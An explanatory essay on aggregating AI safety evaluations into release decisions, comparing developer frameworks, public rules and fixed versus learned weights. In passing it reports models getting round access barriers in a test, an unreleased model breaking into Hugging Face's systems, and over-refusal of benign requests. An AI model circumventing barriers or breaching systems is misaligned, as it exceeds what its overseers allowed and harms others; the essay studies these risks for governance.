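# Combining safety evaluations into AI release decisions: fixed weights, learned weights and expert review

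## What safety evaluations measure and what combining them involves

Safety evaluations test whether an AI model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Developers run them on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before releasing them, and often invite outside groups to run more. The results for one model can be very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports what the company tested and found, has about 210 pages. The developer has to use these results to make a decision about release. Aggregation means turning many evaluation results into one score, level or decision. A developer can do it with a formula or ask people to judge the evidence as a whole, and it is not obvious which works better.

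### What the tests measure

Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, meaning whether the model can do things that would help cause severe harm. Others measure propensities, meaning how the model tends to behave rather than what it is able to do. A third group measures the strength of safeguards, such as refusals trained into the model and filters that block harmful answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has examples of all three.

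TroubleshootingBench is a capability test. PhD scientists wrote out 52 laboratory protocols they had used, and for each they wrote three questions describing a subtle mistake and the failed result. The model has to find the mistake and fix it. OpenAI chose this skill because it believes that a lack of hands-on laboratory knowledge is one of the main barriers to novices creating known biological threats. Twelve experts provided a human baseline, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra answered 48.44% of the questions correctly.

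OpenAI's Respecting Warnings test measures a propensity. It counts how often a model looks for a way round a barrier, such as an error message denying it access, that it meets partway through an office task. GPT-6 Astra did so in 19% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, which OpenAI compares with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than with a rate for people. The 19% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the situations were mostly low-stakes and OpenAI switched off outer controls that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts.

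SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the safeguards with its BioTIER test, which mixes requests that a model should refuse with benign ones. With safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was better at refusing harmful requests but blocked more benign ones. Whether that trade was worth making depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the test does not measure.

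Capability tests also differ in how much effort they take and how closely they resemble the harm in question. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, puts sets of benchmark questions at the low-effort end and simulations of an attack at the other. In these simulations, novices attempt a core sequence of the steps, with and without access to the model, and the developer measures how much access raises their success. Simulations take far longer than benchmarks, but they rest on fewer assumptions about which skills matter.

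### Two steps between the tests and the release

Developers combine safety evaluation results in two steps, though discussions often treat them as one. They first combine the tests within one area of risk, such as biology, to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. They then combine the results across areas with what they know about safeguards and the model's behaviour to decide whether to release it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) makes a roughly similar distinction between risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how bad a harm is, and risk evaluation, which determines whether the risk is acceptable.

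The number of safety tests on which a model exceeds the bar can depend on how its refusals are scored. OpenAI ran four tests for its "High" threshold in biology, which concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. GPT-6 Astra scored above the bar on three of them, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. Models refuse some of the questions, and OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound on what the model knows. On a test of tacit knowledge (the kind people learn only by doing the work), Astra scored 90% with this adjustment and 63.33% without it. The bar was 80%, so without the adjustment Astra would have cleared two of the four tests. OpenAI also suspects that two of the four tests are saturated, meaning that they no longer distinguish between strong models, and is considering retiring them.

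Anthropic relied less on counting when it judged whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed its own higher biology threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to make novel weapons. Mythos 5.1 did well on the automated tests for the threshold. For instance, it beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants at designing RNA sequences. But Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of the threshold, largely because people who worked with it found that it had few new ideas and poor strategic judgement.

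The second step relies even more on judgement. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in the ability to speed up AI research itself. An internal advisory group made a recommendation, drawing on a report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, without adding the ratings together. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI launched in November 2026, has the same ratings in the first two areas and is rated High in the third, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

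A developer can still release a model that has a high risk rating. Very often it does so with safeguards, and the decision is which set of safeguards to use. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with extra blocks on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1, with looser blocks, to people and organisations it has vetted.

A test result can also change the package before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, tested with the outer filters off, that rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading DNA-order screening. The variants with full safeguards had refused all along. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The evaluation led to a repair, which would be hard to capture in a single pass-or-fail score.

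### The two ways to be wrong

The criterion is the outcome that evaluations are meant to predict, most obviously severe harm after release. A test score is only evidence about that outcome, since a model's skill at laboratory questions is not a concern in itself.

A decision based on such evidence can wrongly release a model that is too dangerous or needlessly hold back one that is safe enough. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the testing firm Pattern Labs, argues that an evaluation that misses a critical capability can lead to decisions with serious risks. An evaluation that is too strict restricts useful models, and it may also lose credibility, so that people ignore it when a real danger turns up. On that argument, needless holds today can make wrongful releases more likely later.

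Both errors can be partial, because safeguards can restrict a model to varying degrees. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 passes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, and that Fable is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. To the extent that those requests would have been safe to answer, this is a partial needless hold that burdens legitimate researchers. Methods of aggregation are still easier to compare if the choice is reduced to "release" or "hold", where "hold" means that the model is not released in its present form.

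### Why raw scores do not add up

The simplest formula multiplies each result by a weight, a number that fixes how much that result counts, and adds up the products:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a test result and each w is its weight. The developer withholds the model if S exceeds some cut-off. This rule is compensatory, meaning that a good result on one test can offset a bad result on another. Under a veto rule, one sufficiently bad result blocks release regardless of the other results.

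Results need a common scale before they can be combined, but laboratories report them on different scales. Anthropic's biology results for Mythos 5.1, for example, include scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on long virology tasks, a count of 1 target pathogen out of 10 on a DNA test, and experts' ratings from 0 to 4. The results also need a common direction, since a high number means danger on some tests and safety on others. OpenAI's four current tests for the Critical level in biology illustrate the problems that arise without a common scale and direction. All four measure how well a model predicts biological data. For each test, the table gives the better result from the versions of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI tested.

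| Test | Best score | Threshold | Greater capability means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus shell | 0.528 | 0.600 | a higher score |
| Effects of changes to a protein | 0.40 | 0.60 | a higher score |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 | a higher score |
| Evolution of a virus and its host | 12.58 | 9.40 | a lower score |
| Plain sum | 13.96 | 11.35 | |

Astra fell short of all four thresholds. But if a larger sum means a more dangerous model, Astra's 13.96 makes it look more dangerous than a model that exactly reached every threshold, which would score 11.35. This happens because the last test measures prediction error, so lower scores are better. Reversing that test's sign corrects the order, but the test still accounts for about 85% of the distance between Astra and the thresholds because its small units produce large numbers. Adding the scores therefore gives one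 test nearly all the influence unintentionally.

The usual remedy is to standardise. Take a reference group of earlier models, find their average m on a test and their standard deviation s (roughly, the typical distance of a model from that average), and convert the new model's raw score x:

z = (x − m) / s

When low raw scores mean danger, the sign of z is reversed. In a made-up example, earlier models averaged 30% on a troubleshooting test, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A new model that scores 46% gets z = (46 − 30) / 8 = 2. On a test of prediction error, the earlier models averaged 14.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The new model scores 13.0, so its z is −2, which becomes 2 after the reversal. Both results are now in the same units, and both show that the new model is two standard deviations more capable than the average of the reference group. Equal weights on scores of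 this kind are called unit weights.

Standardising by dividing by s makes a raw point count for more on a test where earlier models had similar scores, so a small improvement there can produce a very large z. With only a few earlier models, the estimate of s is also unreliable. And z measures how unusual a model is rather than how dangerous it is. The choice of reference group matters too. It is common to compare a new model with one already judged safe, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that some of those models were safe only because of particular safeguards, so the argument applies only if the new model has similar ones.

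### Model A and Model B

In an invented example, a developer runs the same five tests of biological misuse on two new models and must choose a method for combining the scores. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average of earlier models judged safe, and a higher score always means a more dangerous model.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 1 | 0 |
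| Protocol troubleshooting | 1 | 0 |
| Planning | 1 | 0 |
| Design work that the model runs as an agent | 1 | 0 |
| Trial with human novices | 1 | 4 |

Among existing tests, TroubleshootingBench would fit the second row, and Anthropic's RNA task, in which the model works on its own for up to two hours with a computer and a data set, would fit the fourth. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a description of a newer test that might also fit the fourth row. In that test, GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory workflow, including changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms.

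Suppose model A is somewhat more capable than its predecessors on every test, while model B falls within the earlier range on four tests and far outside it on the fifth. The developer has to decide which of them to hold back from release.

Model B may be more worrying than model A. The trial with novices comes closest to the criterion, and if untrained people really do succeed much more often with B's help, its average marks on knowledge questions are little reassurance. But such trials are expensive and tend to be small, and the Frontier Model Forum lists statistical power, the ability to detect a real effect, among the things they must take care to maintain. If four other tests of related skills show nothing, the 4 could be due to chance or to something unusual in how the developer ran the trial. None of model A's results is alarming alone, but five independent tests would seldom all come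 out high by chance. The five may not be independent, though, because a model that is better at science in general will tend to do better on all of them, and it is unclear how much danger that adds.

A release decision based on several tests depends on how much each test counts, whether four ordinary results can offset one extreme result, and who decides. Gekker and colleagues recommend deciding, before anyone builds the tests, whether experts will analyse the results or an automatic system will return a verdict. With fixed weights, the developer sets how much each test counts before seeing the results, without estimating the weights from outcome data. With learned weights, the developer estimates them from data, which may be past outcomes, experts' earlier judgements or the way test scores vary together. With expert review, people judge all the evidence together without a formula.

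## How published safety frameworks turn evaluations into decisions

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out the severe harms it is concerned about, its capability thresholds, and what it will do when a model crosses one. The leading developers mostly rely on expert review. Some also set cut-offs for individual tests in advance, but at OpenAI, for example, a score above the cut-off only prompts a group of experts to look more closely. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI assigns weights to its tests.

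### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, the final decision is made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. They work from a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all its released models and some that it uses only internally. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

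Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. If the decision rests largely on the argument that other developers' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it.

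In the report, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains from each kind of threat once safeguards are in place, then assesses the overall risk, and finally explains whether the benefits justify the risks. It gives no rule for combining the separate risks into an overall one. Two teams with the same findings on biological weapons and sabotage could therefore reach different overall assessments while both following the policy.

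Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to make novel ones. The third covers models that do sensitive work and could plausibly sabotage it. The fourth covers models that could automate research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI, though Anthropic currently tests only whether they can automate AI research.

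Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it wants developers to make a strong argument for safety, using the best evidence available at the time. This lets a company drop a test that has become too easy without rewriting its policy. Anthropic acknowledges that developers can disagree about what a good argument looks like. It would prefer to address this by having third parties judge the arguments, but notes that no established organisations or procedures exist for doing so.

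Anthropic currently requires an outside review only when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can disagree in public, but the policy gives them no power to block a release.

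The policy's most precise numbers are in its threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, meaning two years' progress in one, and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. For example, if a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, its annual gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate of progress would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

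These numbers set the limit on acceleration, but Anthropic still has to judge how fast capabilities are improving and how much of that speed comes from AI. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and has revised it twice since February 2026. The latest revision clarifies that a constant or slowing pace does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

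### How Anthropic moved away from preset tests

Anthropic used to rely more on rules fixed in advance. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes these early rules. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards for each. It committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

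That version also relied on evaluations that Anthropic had specified beforehand. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said it made the change because predefined tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

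Anthropic dropped some numerical requirements at the same time, including a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in the scale of training. Its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it used observations and rough predictions, which left it with no reliable way to check whether it was meeting the requirement.

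Version 2.2, which Anthropic adopted in May 2025, still required the company to strengthen its safeguards when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic had also committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to meet the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

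Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate research and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its decision to hold back a model can therefore depend on its competitors as well as on the model's test results.

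Even before version 3.0, people were using their judgement to decide whether a model had crossed the AI research threshold in version 2.2. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely on those assessments alone.

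### OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines preset cut-offs with expert review. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

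OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which can include laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations, and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

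Under OpenAI's framework, the group reviewing the evidence must make a "holistic judgment" based on all of it, including how sound the tests are. OpenAI does not state how many test thresholds a model must exceed, or whether some tests count more than others. The framework therefore does not determine whether a model that exceeds the threshold on two of four tests is High.

The group's power to ask for more evidence can change its decision. Model B in the earlier example had ordinary scores on four tests and an extreme result in a trial with human novices. Such a trial is too slow and expensive to be an automated test, so it would be part of a deep dive. If nobody asked for a deep dive, the group would see only the four ordinary scores and could conclude that the model was below the threshold.

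OpenAI sets the level separately in each area. A model that reaches High in biology needs safeguards against biological misuse even if it is very poor at hacking, so a low level in one area cannot offset a high one in another. Some levels are also defined so that any one of several abilities is enough to reach them. For example, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal.

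OpenAI's most precise threshold, like Anthropic's, concerns the speed of AI research. A model is Critical in self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. A model also counts as Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", a criterion with no numerical threshold.

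Once a model reaches High, the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether its safeguards are good enough. The group considers what the model can do, how it could lead to severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest stronger ones. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

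OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. Because the experts advise the people who appoint them, the board's power to reverse a decision is an important check.

A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its threshold for harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The upper tiers for cyberattacks and weapons closely match the High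 and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has no settled tiers for manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI also explains in this document that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This makes unsafe releases less likely but restricts some models more than necessary. Experts can apply this burden-of-proof rule without assigning a weight to any test.

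### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the decision on 18 August 2026. According to the article, most of the document dates back to 2023, and models are now approaching or reaching the critical levels OpenAI imagined then. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model, Astra. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

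The break-in exposed a gap in rules that mostly concern release, since the model did its damage before OpenAI released it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI calls for going beyond the current framework by combining monitoring, security and alignment (work on making models behave as intended) throughout training and deployment.

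One of the new procedures leaves less room for judgement. When the automated monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The procedure applies to training, testing and other internal use, not to the decision to release a model.

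It is less clear how the new framework will treat a Critical model. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra in August and judged the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. It released the model with stronger protections two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

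On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices. If it adopts one, it will move closer to Anthropic, which already relies more on arguments than on any preset list of tests.

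### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind built its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The September 2025 version pairs these levels with early-warning evaluations, each with a preset alert threshold. The alert should go off before a model reaches the critical level, because the model may improve between rounds of tests. Crossing the threshold triggers a review, and if the model has reached the critical level, a governance body inside the company must find the safety case adequate before release.

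xAI came closer to a numerical rule. In August 2025 it set two limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A model that refused every restricted query but lied in 60% of the MASK cases would fail, so the two results could not offset each other.

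An outsider with the scores could check whether xAI had kept to these limits, which is much harder with a holistic judgement. But both limits concern how the model behaves, and a model can meet them while still having dangerous abilities that someone could bring out by getting round its refusals. The limit of one half also allows a model to lie in almost half of the test cases.

Meta's framework of February 2025 started from outcomes. Experts described threat scenarios and judged how much a model would help someone carry them out. If the model would uniquely enable a scenario, the risk was critical and Meta would stop development. If it would help significantly without enabling the whole scenario, the risk was high and Meta would not release it. The framework set out how Meta would respond to each risk level, but experts still had to judge which level applied.

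METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds among the elements they share. A company can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by comparing one score with a cut-off or by asking a panel of experts, so companies that all use thresholds may still use different methods.

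### Public rules

Public rules require or encourage large developers to publish frameworks, but largely let them decide how to combine results. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter estimate how likely and how severe each risk is. They can express the estimate in words or numbers, as a score, a matrix of likelihood against severity, or a probability distribution. A developer could call one risk "moderate" and give another a probability of 2%, with no obvious way to add the two.

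The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for uncertainty about the risks, the tests and the safeguards. If a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80% on a test, a margin of ten points would mean that the developer treats a score of 70% as dangerous. The Code does not set the size of the margin. Signatories have to explain how they decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, but they do not have to use a formula.

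California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they use their assessments in release decisions. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how to combine results. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply, while Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

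The state can fine a large developer that does not follow its own published framework. This should make the frameworks more credible, but it may also discourage companies from putting numbers in them, because it is much easier to prove that a company has broken a limit of 1 in 20 than that it has failed to exercise holistic judgement.

### Deciding one risk at a time

The table places each framework by its method. For the two sets of public rules, it shows what they leave to the developer.

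| Framework | Numbers | How results lead to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Some in the definition of automated research | Expert review of a written argument |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Preset cut-offs for automated tests | Expert review, which the cut-offs inform |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Preset cut-offs and a definition of severe harm | Expert review, with a safety margin |
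| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Alert thresholds | Cut-offs trigger expert review |
| xAI (August 2025) | Limits of 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 | A separate cut-off for each test |
| Meta (February 2025) | None for combining tests | Expert review of threat scenarios |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Optional in risk estimates | The developer chooses and justifies a method |
| SB 53 (in effect from January 2026) | A definition of catastrophic risk | The developer describes its own method |

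Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that developers decide whether to accept each risk separately, and mostly either don't combine the risks or do so only implicitly. This can hide a large total risk. Suppose a developer accepts any risk with less than a 1.5% chance of causing severe harm, and a model poses four independent risks of 1% each. The developer would accept each risk, but the chance that at least one of the harms occurs is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. Anthropic's experts could notice this problem in the company's overall risk assessment, but Anthropic does not state how they should add up the risks or what total would be too high.

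## The case for fixed weights

The best-known argument for adding up results with fixed weights, rather than leaving experts to combine them, is decades older than AI evaluations. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made it in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), drawing on a 1974 article he wrote with Bernard Corrigan.

### Experts choose and a sum combines

Making a prediction involves choosing what to measure, deciding whether a high value is a good or a bad sign, and combining the measurements. Dawes argues that experts are good at the first two steps and bad at the third, so they should choose the measurements and then simply add them up.

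Dawes cites a study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Expert doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. The problem was in how the doctors combined the features, because the same features did predict survival when Einhorn combined them by regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit known outcomes.

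Combining scores is hard partly because they are on different scales. Suppose one applicant to graduate school has an admissions test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. To choose well, a judge needs to know how widely each score varies among applicants and how well it predicts success. Dawes thinks few judges know either. A safety panel has the same problem when it weighs a percentage on a troubleshooting test against experts' ratings from 0 to 4.

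Dawes calls a weighted sum "proper" if someone chose its weights to predict the outcome as well as possible, usually by regression. An improper linear model gets its weights another way, such as from an expert's intuition or by making them all equal. For instance, Dawes and a colleague predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. They did not estimate the weights of plus one and minus one, and needed to know only which of the two activities is good for a marriage. Among 42 couples in Missouri, only 2 of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, compared with all 12 of the unhappy couples. The samples were small, and the correlation with happiness ranged from 0.40 in one later study to 0.81 in another.

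### Five comparisons

Dawes and Corrigan compared several ways of making the same prediction in five studies. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the true outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Prediction | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Cross-validated regression | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
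| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The model of the judge is a weighted sum fitted to a judge's own predictions. For the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan chose only the sign of each weight and drew its size at random, 10,000 times per study. Cross-validated regression fits the weights to some cases and tests them on others. The optimal weights best fit the full set of cases, so their accuracy is an upper limit rather than a realistic forecast.

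In the first study, 29 clinical psychologists predicted the diagnoses of 861 psychiatric patients from 11 scores on a personality test. The two rows on grades cover the same 90 graduate students and 10 measurements, but with different judges. The faculty ratings cover 111 students and use three measurements. In the last study, people in a laboratory learned to guess values that the experimenters had calculated from the size, shape and greyness of ellipses.

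Equal weights beat the average judge in all five rows but had mixed results against cross-validated regression. They beat regression narrowly on grades, by 0.60 to 0.57, and by a wider margin on faculty ratings. The two rows on grades count as one win because they use the same students and measurements. On the psychiatric diagnoses, equal weights lost by 0.34 to 0.46. Squaring these figures shows that equal weights accounted for about 12% of the variation and regression for about 21%.

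The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. The psychiatric study had 78 patients for each score, but the study of grades had only nine students for each measurement. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, called the wins over regression anomalous, attributed them to having too few cases, and recommended regression wherever a reasonable sample of known outcomes exists. Dawes's case for equal weights therefore applies mainly when there is no such sample.

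Dawes argued in 1971 that a model of a judge beats the judge because it keeps the judge's sound principles and removes the effects of boredom, headaches and fatigue. He changed his mind about what experts contribute after a research assistant tried random weights, which did about as well as the models of the judges. The experts knew whether a high value on each measurement was good or bad, and their knowledge of how much each measurement mattered added little to that. If safety experts are similar, a developer should ask them which tests to run and what a high score means, and worry less about their opinions on weights.

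### Why the exact weights matter little

Weighted sums tend to have a flat maximum, where weights near the best ones predict almost as well as the best ones. Suppose one developer scores models by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are standardised test scores. Even if X and Y are uncorrelated, the two totals have a correlation of 0.80, because each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.93.

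Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated the average loss from using equal weights instead of the true ones. Suppose the true weights of several unrelated tests could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 with equal probability, and someone uses 0.5 for all of them. Wainer puts the expected loss at 1/96 of the outcome's variance per test. This is too low by a factor of two, since the variance of a uniform distribution of width 0.5 is 1/48. With three tests, the corrected loss is about 6% of the variance, compared with the 81% or so that the best weights would explain. This loss is still modest, and it assumes that the alternative is to use the true weights. In practice, people estimate weights from data, and the estimates partly fit chance patterns in the sample, whereas equal weights cannot overfit because they use no data.

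Dawes also gives the reasoning behind a formula for how well an equally weighted sum predicts. Let m be the number of standardised tests, r their average correlation with the outcome, and c their average correlation with one another. The covariance between the sum and the outcome is m·r, and the variance of the sum is m + m(m − 1)c. The correlation between the sum and the outcome is therefore

m·r / √(m + m(m − 1)c)

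If five tests each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and are uncorrelated with one another, their sum has a correlation of 1.5/√5 = 0.67 with the outcome. If their average correlation with one another is 0.5, that falls to 1.5/√15 = 0.39. Adding five more such tests would raise it only to 0.40, and no number of them could take it past 0.42. *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2004) also points out these diminishing returns. A developer would do better to add a test that measures something new than another virology quiz.

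Danger may not be additive, however. An attacker might need planning, laboratory skill and design ability together, which would suggest multiplying the scores. Rorer, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, tested how much this matters by programming a computer to make admissions decisions under 11 rules, some far from additive. A simple sum reproduced the decisions of a multiplying rule with a correlation of 0.88. Such approximations work as long as a higher score on one test never means less danger, whatever the other scores are. Dawes adds that measurement errors make the best formula closer to a simple sum.

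But Rorer also found that the rules, which agree about consistent candidates, disagree about uneven ones. If an applicant had excellent scores except for one very low one, a committee that judges applicants by their lowest score would reject them, while a committee that counts strengths would offer them a place. Model B is also very uneven, with four ordinary results and one extreme one.

### When the weights do matter

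Einhorn and Hogarth worked out in 1975 when equal weights are a good substitute for regression. The direction of each test's relationship with the outcome should be known, and the tests should correlate positively with one another. For example, if five tests all correlate at 0.5 with one another, any set of non-negative weights gives totals that correlate at 0.77 or higher with the equally weighted totals. Regression predicts more accurately when some tests are much better predictors than others and there are enough cases to measure the difference.

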